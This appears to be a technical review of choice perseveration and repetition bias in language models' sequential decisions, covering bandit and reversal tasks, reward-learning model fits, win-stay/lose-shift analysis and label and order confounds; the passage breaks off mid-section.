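# Choice perseveration and repetition bias in language models' sequential decisions

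## Repeated choices, reward learning and the standard fit

Choice perseveration is a tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of how they turned out. Psychologists study it in people and animals, usually by having a subject make a long series of small decisions and see the outcome of each. Researchers now run large language models through the same experiments, and the models often repeat their choices a great deal. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave three models two options that were each rewarded 25% of the time, so neither was better. At the strictest sampling setting, DeepSeek chose one option at least 80% of the time in 97% of its runs, Gemini-2.5 did so in 95%, and GPT-4.1 in 90%.

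Researchers usually explain such behaviour with a method from cognitive science. They write down a simple rule for learning from rewards, find the parameter values that best fit the observed choices, and interpret those values as a description of the chooser. Most of the problems arise in the interpretation, because a rule about rewards describes every choice in terms of rewards, whatever its cause.

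### A bandit task made of text

The experiment is a bandit task, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a simple version as its teaching example. A player repeatedly chooses among a few machines, or "arms", each of which pays 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise pays 0. The player doesn't know these probabilities at first and usually sees only what the chosen machine paid, so they have to play a machine to learn about it.

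A language model plays the game entirely through text. Wang and colleagues instruct the model to act as a space explorer who picks Planet X or Planet Y each round, wants as many gold coins as possible, and should answer with one letter. The prompt then lists all earlier trials, one per line, as "In Trial 1, you went to Planet X and found 100 gold coins" or the same with "found nothing". It ends with the question of which planet to visit next, followed by "A: Planet", so the obvious next token (the unit of text a model produces in one step) is X or Y. The experimenters limit the reply to one token and record the letter.

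A program outside the model then draws the reward, adds a line to the list and sends the longer prompt back. This happens 100 times per run. The model's weights don't change and only the text carries over between calls, so the model has to work out anything it learns about the planets from the list each time. Researchers call this in-context learning. Each line records the choice as well as its outcome, so by trial 50 the prompt for a model that has mostly visited Planet X contains the words "Planet X" dozens of times, whether or not the visits were rewarded.

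Other groups vary how they present the task. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, used a cover story about visiting casinos, labelled the slot machines with random letters and shuffled the order in which the question named them. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, listed only a step number, an action and a reward on each line, and let the model reason before it answered. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, compared the raw list with a summary that gives only each arm's number of plays and average reward. This summary omits the order of the choices, so the model cannot see which arm it chose last. The instructions for a four-armed task in *Cross-Centaur* (2026) still ask for only the letter of the selected option.

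Decoding temperature deserves more attention than it usually gets. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the temperature controls how a program picks one. At temperature 1 the program draws in proportion to the model's probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token. Schubert and colleagues used temperature 0, as did Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) in *CogBench*, a set of seven psychology experiments that they ran on 35 language models.

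### The learning rule and the choice rule

The standard description has two parts. The first is the Rescorla–Wagner model, a learning rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It keeps an estimated value V for each option. After the player chooses option a and receives reward r, the estimate moves part of the way towards what happened:

V(a) ← V(a) + α · (r − V(a))

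The term in brackets is the prediction error, the outcome received minus the value expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the old estimate. At α = 1 the new estimate equals the last outcome, and earlier outcomes have no effect. At α = 0.1 each outcome moves the estimate by a tenth of the error, so the estimate reflects many past outcomes and one bad result changes it little. The option that the player did not choose keeps its old value.

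The second part turns values into choices. With two options X and Y, the softmax rule gives

P(X) = exp(β · V(X)) / [exp(β · V(X)) + exp(β · V(Y))]

which is the same as 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [V(X) − V(Y)])). Only the difference between the two values matters. The inverse temperature β sets how strictly choices follow that difference. At β = 0 the player tosses a coin. As β grows, the player takes the higher-valued option more and more reliably, however small its lead. Suppose X leads by 0.2: then P(X) is 0.55 at β = 1, 0.73 at β = 5 and 0.98 at β = 20.

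Decoding temperature and inverse temperature are easy to confuse. The experimenter sets the decoding temperature before the run, whereas the researcher estimates the inverse temperature afterwards from the choices. A high decoding temperature makes choices more random, while a high inverse temperature means they are more rigid. Papers also use the symbol τ differently. Wang and colleagues use it for the inverse temperature, while Colas, O'Doherty and Grafton (2024), in *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, use it for the temperature itself.

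### Fitting, and fitting the wrong model

Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. For candidate values of α and β, researchers run the learning rule through the log, using the choices and rewards that actually occurred, and record the probability that the softmax rule gave to the chosen option on each trial. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the log under those values. Researchers repeat this for other values and keep the pair with the highest likelihood. In practice they add logarithms, because a product of hundreds of numbers below 1 soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. In *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) formulate the fitting of a closely related model as minimising the negative log-likelihood subject to the learning rule,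 and prove that this problem is not convex. A search can therefore stop at a local optimum, so Wilson and Collins advise starting it from many different points. Some groups use Bayesian versions, which combine the likelihood with prior beliefs about the parameters.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. The search still returns the best-fitting α and β without any warning, but their values then also reflect behaviour unrelated to learning rates or inverse temperatures.

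Wilson and Collins simulated players who learned by the Rescorla–Wagner rule but also had a fixed bias towards the left-hand option, then fitted two models to the same simulated choices. The model with a bias term gave estimates of the learning rate and inverse temperature close to the true values, while the model without one gave much worse estimates of both. Comparing several models only partly protects against this error. The comparison ranks only the models the researcher thought of, as Wilson and Collins point out, so it can't identify a cause that none of them includes.

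### Five trials by hand

A log of a player's five choices between X and Y illustrates the problem. A win gives a reward of 1. Both values start at 0.5, with α = 0.5 and β = 5. The last column gives the probability of each choice, computed from the values just before that choice.

| Trial | Choice | Reward | V(X) afterwards | V(Y) afterwards | Probability of this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
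| 1 | Y | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 2 | X | 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.78 |
| 3 | X | 1 | 0.875 | 0.250 | 0.92 |
| 4 | X | 1 | 0.938 | 0.250 | 0.96 |
| 5 | X | 0 | 0.469 | 0.250 | 0.97 |

On trial 1 the player expects 0.5 from Y and gets nothing, so the prediction error is −0.5. Adding half of that error to the estimate lowers V(Y) to 0.25. Three wins then raise V(X) to 0.938. The loss on trial 5 produces a prediction error of −0.938 and halves V(X).

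For the sixth choice, X still leads by 0.219. Multiplied by β, that is 1.09, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.09)) is 0.75, so the reward learner will probably choose X again, straight after a loss. Ordinary learning produces this repeat, though it can look like stubbornness. With a learning rate of 0.1 the probability would be 0.65, and with a learning rate of 1 it would be exactly 0.50, since each option gave no reward the last time the player tried it. If both values start at 0, as they do in the fit by Wang and colleagues, the probability rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

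A player who ignores the rewards and repeats the last choice nine times out of ten would also most likely choose X on trial 6, with probability 0.9, because the last choice was X. If X had given no reward on trials 3 and 4, the reward learner's probability of choosing X again would have fallen to 0.31, while the repeater's would still be 0.9. But the log contains only the rewards that were actually given, so it doesn't show this difference.

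Suppose the sixth choice is X. The reward learner and the repeater are then nearly indistinguishable on trials 3 to 6, which are all repeats, because they give the observed choices joint probabilities of 0.64 and 0.66. They differ on trial 2, the only switch, to which the reward learner gave a probability of 0.78 and the repeater 0.10. The same is true well beyond this toy example. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a rule that only repeats can predict most of an adaptive player's choices and will miss mainly at the switches. When both planets were equally rewarding, the language models in the study by Wang and colleagues changed planet after only 3% to 9% of losses at the strictest sampling setting, which leaves little data to distinguish a reward learner from a repeater.

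### What one sees and what causes it

Repetition is the observed fact that a choice equals the previous one, whatever the reason, and it can be counted in a log. Perseveration is a tendency to repeat past choices regardless of their outcomes. It is one possible cause of repetition, and inferring it from repeated choices takes an argument or an experiment.

Colas and colleagues list "habit", "choice stickiness", "response inertia" and "behavioral momentum" among the names for roughly the same tendency to repeat past choices. They prefer "hysteresis" because past actions can also push a player towards alternating, and in their own study of people pressing buttons, alternation was more common than repetition. "Perseveration" also has a related meaning in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the player has to discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. A perseveration error in that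 test is a failure to adapt to the new rule.

Colas and colleagues also classify the influences on a choice by what each depends on. Learned value depends on outcomes. A constant bias towards one action depends on neither outcomes nor earlier choices. Hysteresis depends on earlier choices but not on their outcomes. These influences are distinct, but they tend to be correlated in a finite log because a player who has learned that X is rewarding will also have chosen X often.

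Apart from perseveration, a language model may repeat itself for any of these reasons:

- The option it chose before has the higher learned value, and a player who learns more from good surprises than from bad ones repeats all the more, as *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* points out.
- It prefers a label: Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that names such as "Highest" could hold some models to the worst-paying arm.
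- It prefers a place in the list, as when Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, estimated a clear pull towards whichever option the prompt named first.
- Near-deterministic decoding turns a slight preference into a fixed one, since at temperature 0 a model that puts 51% on X and 49% on Y will answer X every time.
- It copies text, picking whatever action fills its context: when one action dominated the history, the smallest Gemma2 model that Schmied and colleagues tested chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, whatever it paid, against 14% for the largest.

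Some of these explanations are compatible with each other. Copying earlier choices regardless of reward meets the definition of perseveration. The copying explanation adds a hypothesis about the mechanism, perhaps circuits such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. Decoding strengthens a preference that has some other cause.

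The usual precautions don't fully remove this confound. Shuffling the order of the options on every trial keeps a position preference from being mistaken for a tendency to repeat choices. Drawing new letters for each run, as Schubert and colleagues did, evens out label preferences only across runs. The letters stay the same within a run, so a model biased toward the letter F will keep choosing Machine F in a way that looks just like perseveration.

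A language model may choose X repeatedly because it has learned a high value for X, because it has a bias toward the letter X, or because it tends to copy the last line. All three can produce the same string of Xs, and a fit that includes only reward learning will describe each in terms of α and β.

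## Counting repetitions after wins and after losses

Sorting the choices in a log by whether they followed a win or a loss rules out some explanations without requiring a model of learning. If a player repeats 90% of its choices after wins and 20% after losses, the outcomes clearly affect what it does next. If it repeats 90% after both, the outcomes may have no effect.

### The basic counts

Win-stay is the share of wins after which the player makes the same choice again. Lose-shift is the share of losses after which the player makes a different one. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) uses these definitions for an experiment with people, which serves as a comparison below. Subtracting lose-shift from 1 gives the share of losses after which the player stays, which can be compared directly with win-stay.

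A player who tosses a coin between two options scores 0.5 on both win-stay and lose-shift, but chance levels change when there are more options. For a game with three options, *Variability in competitive decision-making speed and quality against exploiting and exploitative opponents* gives chance levels of 33% for win-stay and 67% for lose-shift. The human players scored 44% and 74%. Their lose-shift score is only slightly above chance, though it would look like strong sensitivity to losses in a two-option task.

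Some experiments include a reversal, in which the experimenter swaps which option gives more reward without announcing it. Perseveration length is the number of times in a row that the player keeps choosing the old best option after the swap. A player who learns slowly from rewards will also have a long perseveration length, even with no tendency to repeat choices. Researchers define the related "perseverative error" in several ways. *Computational analysis of probabilistic reversal learning deficits in male subjects* requires at least one return to the old option after a loss has signalled the reversal, while *Modeling flexible behavior in childhood to adulthood shows age-dependent learning mechanisms* requires two or more errors in a row. Figures from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

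Averages can also hide runs that never adapt. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices, in 32 runs with a single reversal at trial 50. On average it moved away from the old option only weakly, and in some runs it didn't move away at all.

First-choice bias is the share of runs that start with a particular option. The prompt contains no history at that point, so neither learning nor perseveration can explain a lopsided result. In Wang and colleagues' equal-payoff bandit, models almost always chose X first.

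### Splitting the log-odds of staying

Two numbers summarise win-stay and lose-shift more usefully than the raw shares do. Let p(W) be the probability of staying after a win and p(L) the probability of staying after a loss. The log-odds of a probability p is ln[p / (1 − p)], which is 0 when p is 0.5, positive when staying is more likely than switching, and negative when it is less likely. Then

average = ½ · [log-odds of p(W) + log-odds of p(L)]

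difference = log-odds of p(W) − log-odds of p(L)

The average of the log-odds of repeating after a win and after a loss measures repetition regardless of outcome, and the difference between them measures the effect of the outcome. Log-odds suit this because the softmax rule works on the same scale. With two options, the log-odds of choosing X are β · [V(X) − V(Y)]. A tendency to repeat and a response to reward can be added on this scale, whereas raw probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1.

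Here is an invented log of 17 choices, with + for a win and − for a loss:

X+ X+ X− X+ X− Y− Y+ Y+ X+ X− X+ X+ X− X− Y− Y− Y+

It contains 16 pairs of neighbouring choices, eight of which follow a win and eight a loss.

| Previous outcome | Stays | Switches | Share of stays | Log-odds of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 7 | 1 | 0.875 | 1.95 |
| Loss | 6 | 2 | 0.750 | 1.10 |

Win-stay is 0.875 and lose-shift is 0.25. The log odds of staying after a win and after a loss average 1.52, which corresponds to staying 82% of the time, and differ by 0.85. This player repeats a great deal and responds to outcomes a little, if at all. If the pairs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1/7 + 1/1 + 1/6 + 1/2), or 1.35, so sixteen pairs are too few to tell whether outcomes matter. The average has half that standard error and is more than two standard errors above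 zero.

A logistic regression gives the same two numbers. It predicts stay or switch from the previous outcome, coded +0.5 for a win and −0.5 for a loss, as *Computational analysis of probabilistic reversal learning deficits in male subjects* does. The intercept is the average and the coefficient is the difference. The regression is more convenient with many runs because it can give each run its own intercept. Language models often never switch after a win, which makes the log-odds infinite. A common remedy is to add half a count to each cell, which turns eight stays out of eight into ln(8.5 / 0.5), or 2.83.

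The average can also be negative. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* describes people who tended to switch locations whether or not their last choice had been rewarded.

### Why this is only a first look

The split uses only the last outcome, but a reward learner's choices also depend on earlier ones. In the earlier five-trial example, three wins were enough to make a pure reward learner likely to stay after a loss. Ordinary learning should therefore produce a positive average whenever the player has found a good option.

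Animal data show the same dependence on older outcomes. In *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission*, rats were more likely to return to a feeder after two wins in a row there than after wins in general.

The difference can mislead as well. Suppose a player picks X on 90% of trials regardless of past outcomes, and X wins 80% of the time while Y wins 20%. Most of the player's wins then come from X, which it will probably pick again anyway, and Y accounts for a larger share of its losses than of its wins. The player stays after 88% of wins and 65% of losses, a log-odds difference of 1.34. Someone reading only that number would conclude that the player learns from outcomes. If both options won equally often, the difference would be zero and the average would be 1.52, the same as in the invented log. A preference for one label can therefore look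 like either learning from outcomes or a tendency to repeat the previous choice.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, found a version of this problem in a more complicated two-stage task. Their simulated learner ignored how it had reached a reward, yet its stay probabilities seemed to depend on it. This happened because the values the learner held at the start of a trial were correlated with what then happened on that trial. Adding a predictor for whether the choice had been correct removed the false effect. Researchers can make the same correction in a bandit task because they know which arm is better.

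Win-stay on its own is even harder to interpret. In *Sex-dependent effects of early life stress on reinforcement learning*, it correlated at 0.51 with the animals' fitted stickiness parameter, the weight a choice model gives to having chosen an option before, apart from its value. Win-stay on the better option correlated at 0.52 with the learning rate for rewards.

A regression over more past trials partly separates the effects of older wins from those of older choices. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* predicts staying from the last ten trials. Each trial contributes one term for having chosen the current option, one for a reward from the current option, and one for a reward from a different option. If the choice terms remain large with the reward terms included, older wins are a less likely explanation for the repetition. However, the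 regression has thirty coefficients, and a model that almost never switches provides little information for estimating them.

### When the better option keeps changing

Reversals help because, after one, the option a player has chosen most often may no longer be the better one. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 on a reversal task. Each model repeatedly chose between planets E and V, and each choice gained or lost 100 gold coins. The prompt included all earlier choices and outcomes, along with a warning that the better planet might change several times and that even the better planet would sometimes lose coins.

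The task had three hidden states, in which planet E won 80%, 50% or 20% of the time and planet V won the rest. Every run began with E as the better planet. The state changed once the model had chosen the target planet in 7 of its last 10 trials, or after 16 trials if it had not. The target was the better planet or, in the tied state, the one that had recently been worse. The states followed a set order under the fixed schedule, while under the random schedule the program drew the next state from the other two. Each model completed 200 runs of 250 trials under each schedule, at a decoding temperature of 1.

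The human figures come from an experiment by Schaaf and colleagues, which used the same states, switching rule and number of trials. Their participants chose between a circle and a square for small amounts of real money.

| Player | Schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration length | Regret after a switch (coins) | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.035 | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
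| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.038 | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 0.235 | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 0.210 | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.241 | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.209 | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
| People | Human experiment | 0.495 | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

Regret is the expected number of coins the player gave up by not choosing the better planet, counted over at most 20 trials after a switch. Lose-shift is calculated only from pairs of trials within the same state.

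People changed planet after about half of their losses, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 after a fifth to a quarter, and DeepSeek after fewer than one in 25. All three models had a win-stay rate above 0.93. These rates are averages over runs, so log-odds calculated from them are rough. Under the fixed schedule, the log-odds of repeating a choice after a win and after a loss average at least 1.9 for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 and differ by at least 1.4, so both models repeated a lot and also responded to outcomes. DeepSeek's average is at least 2.9. Its difference would be zero if its win-stay rate were 0.965, which the reported range allows, so DeepSeek may have repeated its choices almost regardless of outcome.

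Total wins differ much less than perseveration lengths do. Under the random schedule, Gemini-3-Flash won 136 times and people won 137, although Gemini's perseveration length was more than three times theirs. This is partly because the total can't vary much in this task. The two planets' chances of a win add up to 100% in every state, so tossing a coin wins 125 times on average. A player who knew the state on every trial would win only about 160 to 175 times, because a state with a good planet ends soon after the player settles on it. DeepSeek's total did show a problem, since it was below the coin-toss average under both schedules. But perseveration alone doesn't explain its 84 wins. Under the rules of the task, a player who always picked the same planet should win about 100 times or more. Either DeepSeek's few switches came at bad moments or something else in the set-up reduced its wins.

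DeepSeek's average perseveration lengths are 19.6 and 27.4 trials, although no state lasts more than 16. The averages can exceed 16 because the published formula keeps counting until the player first leaves the old planet, even if the state has changed again and the old planet is good once more. The count also includes the first trial after the switch, when no player could know that anything had changed. The average of 27.4 therefore doesn't mean that DeepSeek made 27 bad choices in a row.

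The random schedule can go from "E is better" to the tied state and back to "E is better", which never happens under the fixed schedule. This should happen before about a quarter of the states that have a better planet. Choosing E throughout that sequence is correct, but the published formula still adds those choices to the perseveration length. This alone would increase the length and lower regret. Wang and colleagues found both effects under the random schedule and conclude that unpredictable change made the models more persistent. That conclusion is a good deal weaker than the finding of a large gap between DeepSeek and the other two models, which still holds because all three faced the same rules.

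### Following the last outcome is not perseveration

Another result sounds similar but means almost the opposite. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared the choices of GPT-4o mini and Gemini-1.5 Flash with those of a "recency player". Averaged over four tasks, the models matched this player on 78% to 91% of choices, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented the history, while people matched it on 67%.

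Horowitz and Plonsky define the recency player as one who picks whichever option paid more in the previous round. This rule depends only on outcomes, not on which option the player chose last. Their players saw both payoffs each round, so the rule also applies to the option they had passed up. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the recency player is a learner that updates both options with a learning rate of 1 and always takes the one with the higher value.

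One of the four tasks clearly distinguishes this rule from perseveration. In each round, either option A yielded 6 and B nothing, or B yielded 9 and A nothing, with equal probability. A recency player changes its choice about half the time, so a player that always repeats its previous choice would match it on only half of the rounds. When the history took the form of an ongoing chat, both models matched the recency player on 100% of choices, which perseveration can't produce.

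The other tasks are less informative. In one of them, B paid 1 in 90% of rounds and lost 10 in the rest, while A always paid 0. A player who always chose B would match the recency player on 90% of rounds. The averages also hide a case where the recency rule fits badly. On a task where A always paid 0 and B usually lost 1, GPT-4o mini in chat form matched the recency player only 56% of the time. It matched a win-stay/lose-shift player 92% of the time. That player switches whenever the last payoff was not positive, so on this task it alternates on nearly every round.

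These older models seem to have reacted strongly to the latest outcome, while the newer ones in the reversal study reacted weakly to losses. The feedback also differed. A player who sees that the other option has just paid 9 has a much better reason to switch than one who sees only its own loss. None of these experiments varied the model and the feedback separately, so it's unclear which matters more.

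### Tasks in which models switch more than people

Language models don't repeat themselves in every sequential task. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which 2 to 17 players each submit a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The players can't communicate. After each round, they all learn whether the sum was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. A game lasts at most 15 rounds.

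Human players often kept the same number from one round to the next, especially as the group got close to the target. Some kept the same guess through an entire game, including 4% of players in small groups and 19% in large ones. No model player did. The models, which included versions of DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama, often began by changing their guesses every round or nearly every round, and they generally still switched far more than people at the end. Maini and colleagues call this an "action bias".

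They also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, by rewarding it for keeping its guess. Its probability of doing so rose from near 0 to near 100% during training. The groups that solved the most games often had intermediate probabilities, since a group can't correct an error if no members change their guesses and will overshoot if all of them do.

The game favours switching more than a bandit task does, because players choose from a range of numbers and feedback such as "too high by 25" gives them an obvious reason to change their choice. The result therefore doesn't contradict the reversal study, but it is evidence against the idea that language models generally repeat their last choice.

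Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tests this more directly, because the task involves no rewards. Foster told six recent models to choose one letter with probability one half and another letter otherwise, ten times in a row, and showed them their own earlier choices. Independent coin tosses would switch on half of consecutive decisions. Five of the models switched on 80% to 99% of them, and the sixth, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, on 41%. A list of past choices mostly produced alternation here, but the models reasoned before they answered, and the instruction gave them a balance to aim for. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. When the instructions made one letter more likely, four of the six models chose that letter nearly every time.

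Models also differ from one another on the same task. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), players could stick with a goal or drop it for a better offer. GPT-5 scored 4.55 on a measure of persistence, compared with 3.17 for people and 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed goals once in 10 of its 40 runs and never in the other 30.

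### How much repetition is too much

People are the usual standard, but their scores vary and are not zero. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* attributes a strong tendency to repeat past choices to both humans and other animals. The human sample in the reversal task was also selected. Schaaf and colleagues analysed 47 of the 154 people who completed the first session, because many never returned for the second and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 55%. This selection suited their aim of estimating parameters reliably, but it removes people who adapted badly from the human benchmark, while the models' figures include every run.

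An optimal player is a stricter standard, and its behaviour depends on the task. If the right option is always rewarded and the wrong one never is, a single loss means that the options have reversed. The best strategy is therefore to stay after every win and shift after every loss, as *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) notes for a task of this kind. In that task, humans came very close to this strategy, while macaques took several trials to adjust.

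Shifting after every loss is a mistake when good options sometimes lose. *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* told participants to ignore occasional misleading feedback. Suppose a player choosing between the 80% and 20% planets is 90% sure that E is the better one, so the odds are 9 to 1, leaving aside the tied state. A loss on E is four times as likely if V is better, so one loss cuts the odds to 2.25 to 1, and the player should stay with E. A second loss in a row cuts them to 0.56 to 1, and the player should switch to V. A lose-shift well below 1 is therefore reasonable in this task, and models need not match the human value of 0.495. DeepSeek's 0.035 is hard to defend on any such calculation, because losses in a row are common once the better planet has changed.

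In a bandit whose reward probabilities never change, a player who has identified the best arm should rarely leave it, so for that player a lose-shift rate near zero is a sign of success. If all the arms are equally likely to give a reward, repeating a choice never lowers the expected reward.

A third comparison is with a greedy learner, which always takes the option with the best average so far. It explores too little and may repeat a mediocre choice for a long time, even though it has no tendency to repeat for its own sake. This comparison is the most useful of the three for detecting perseveration because it shows how much repetition learned value alone can produce. Horowitz and Plonsky included such a player, and the language models they tested matched it on only 51% to 67% of choices, compared with 65% for people. The reversal study has no greedy baseline. Running one through the same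 250 trials would take little compute and would make the perseveration lengths much easier to interpret.

### Labels and order

Wang and colleagues checked for label and order preferences in the reversal study by reversing the order of the planets in the prompt and replacing E and V with other letter pairs. They compared first choices, learning curves and the last 50 trials, and found similar learning throughout. They chose E and V because that pair was less sensitive to order, so order did have some effect with the other pairs. The main design still has a weakness, because E was the better planet at the start of every run. Any initial preference for E would have been rewarded early and would have looked like fast learning.

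Foster's design is more thorough. He used three pairs of letters, assigned the letters to the actions in both possible ways and listed the actions in both orders, which makes twelve versions of every prompt. In a game where the payoffs gave the models no reason to prefer either action, Gemma 4 chose the one listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. The models gave nearly the same answer every time to any one prompt, but their choices split almost exactly in half across the twelve versions because each action was listed first in half of them.

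Because such a preference persists within each run, it is better to calculate win-stay, lose-shift and perseveration length separately for each version and compare the results. If lose-shift is 0.05 when the good option comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, the difference is probably due to position.

Meaningful labels affect choices even more strongly. Austin and colleagues scored regret in a three-armed task from 0 for always choosing the best arm to 1 for always choosing the worst. When the worst arm was named "Highest", Qwen3-32B scored between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the cover story. With random strings such as "f4tjo5" as labels, it scored about 0.16, about the same as UCB1, a standard algorithm that gives extra credit to arms it has tried less often. Random strings helped OLMo-3.1-32B less, and it still scored 0.47 in two of the three cover stories. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was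 much harder to mislead. With only ten runs per condition, the smaller differences are uncertain, but the effect of "Highest" on Qwen and OLMo is far too large to be noise.

These prompts summarised the history as an average reward per arm, so the models had no list of past choices to copy. They still stayed with a bad arm for most of the run, which shows how much apparent perseveration a label can produce even without such a list.

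The wording of outcomes needs as much attention as the names of the options. Austin and colleagues forced the first choice, varied its reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then tried another arm. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to try another arm when the reward was negative. In the reversal study a loss cost 100 coins, whereas in the equal-payoff bandit it meant finding nothing. The lose-shift figures from these two experiments therefore aren't directly comparable, even though the same researchers ran both.

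## Adding a repetition term to the choice model

The Rescorla–Wagner learner repeats a choice only because of the rewards that choice has produced. To describe repetition that doesn't depend on rewards, researchers add a term for past choices. Different versions of this term predict different behavior after a player breaks a long run of identical choices.

### The available terms

The simplest model drops learned values altogether. It turns the two shares from the previous section into free parameters:

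P(same choice again) = p(W) after a win, p(L) after a loss

With more than two options, the model splits the remaining probability equally among the others. Fitting this win-stay/lose-shift model takes no search, because the best estimates are the observed rates of staying after a win and shifting after a loss. The model suits short logs and tasks with only two outcomes. It is also a good baseline, because if a learning model can't predict choices better than these two rates, there is no reason in the data to assume a memory longer than one trial. It can't describe a player who becomes less likely to switch after many wins.

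The one-step stickiness model keeps the learned values and adds a bonus for the last choice:

P(k) ∝ exp(β · V(k) + κ · L(k))

Here L(k) is 1 for the option chosen on the previous trial and 0 for every other option, and "∝" means that the results must be divided by their sum to give probabilities. The stickiness parameter κ is in log-odds, so when all values are equal, the odds of repeating the last choice over any one alternative are e^κ to 1. A negative κ describes alternation. In the five-trial example, adding κ = 1 raises the probability of choosing X on the sixth trial from 0.75 to 0.89.

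Win-stay/lose-shift is a special case of this model, in which the learning rate is 1 and the value of the unchosen option always returns to 0.5. The log-odds of staying are then κ + β/2 after a win and κ − β/2 after a loss. Their average is κ and their difference is β, the same two numbers as in the earlier split of the log-odds.

A choice trace looks further back. It has its own decay rate d, between 0 and 1:

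C(k) ← C(k) + d · (A(k) − C(k))

P(k) ∝ exp(β · V(k) + κ · C(k))

A(k) is 1 if the player has just chosen k and 0 otherwise. At d = 1 the trace is the same as the one-step bonus, and at lower values it builds up gradually. With d = 0.1, ten choices of X in a row bring C(X) from 0 to 0.65. If the player then tries Y once, C(X) is still 0.59 while C(Y) is only 0.10, so the trace favours going back to X, whereas a one-step bonus would favour staying with Y. The trials after a single departure from a long run therefore distinguish the two models.

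A language model that copies the last line of its prompt should choose as if it had a one-step bonus, whereas one with a frequency bias, which picks the most common action in the prompt, should choose as if it had a trace with a low d. When d is very low, the trace is hard to tell apart from a constant preference for one label unless the experimenter swaps the labels between runs. The hybrid model, covered in a later section, combines a choice trace with separate learning rates for outcomes that are better and worse than expected.

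The last option is a logistic regression on past choices and past rewards. Brian Lau and Paul Glimcher published this form in 2005 in a study of two monkeys, and found that they needed both kinds of predictor to describe the animals' choices:

ln[P(X) / P(Y)] = b + Σ r(j) · [reward from X − reward from Y, j trials ago] + Σ c(j) · [1 if X, −1 if Y, j trials ago]

The constant b captures a fixed preference for X. Each lag j has its own reward coefficient r(j) and choice coefficient c(j), so the regression doesn't assume that the influence of past rewards and choices fades in any particular way. It can represent a player who avoids the last choice but returns to older ones, which a single trace cannot. Like the ten-trial regression in the previous section, it needs many coefficients.

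The choice coefficients also depend on how one codes a loss. In the invented log of 17 choices, the log-odds of staying were 1.95 after a win and 1.10 after a loss. A one-lag regression with rewards coded 1 and 0 gives c = 1.10, the log-odds after a loss, because the reward term is then zero. Coding rewards as +0.5 and −0.5 gives c = 1.52, the average of the two log-odds. Both codings are valid, but only the second makes c a measure of repetition regardless of outcome.

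If the value of an unchosen option decays towards 0 at the learning rate α, the regression coefficients for a learner with a choice trace are r(j) = β · α · (1 − α)^(j−1) and c(j) = κ · d · (1 − d)^(j−1). The standard learner keeps the value of an unchosen option unchanged, so some of its learning ends up in the choice coefficients. Even a regression with many lags therefore doesn't perfectly separate learning from the choice trace.

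### Why a player might repeat itself

In a 2020 paper on the origin of perseveration, the psychologist Samuel Gershman argued that it saves complexity. A policy is complex, in his sense, to the extent that the player's choices depend on the situation. He measures this as the mutual information between situations and actions, which is zero for a player who behaves identically everywhere. If a player wants as much reward as possible under a limit on complexity, the best policy is

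P(k in situation s) ∝ exp(β · V(s, k) + ln F(k))

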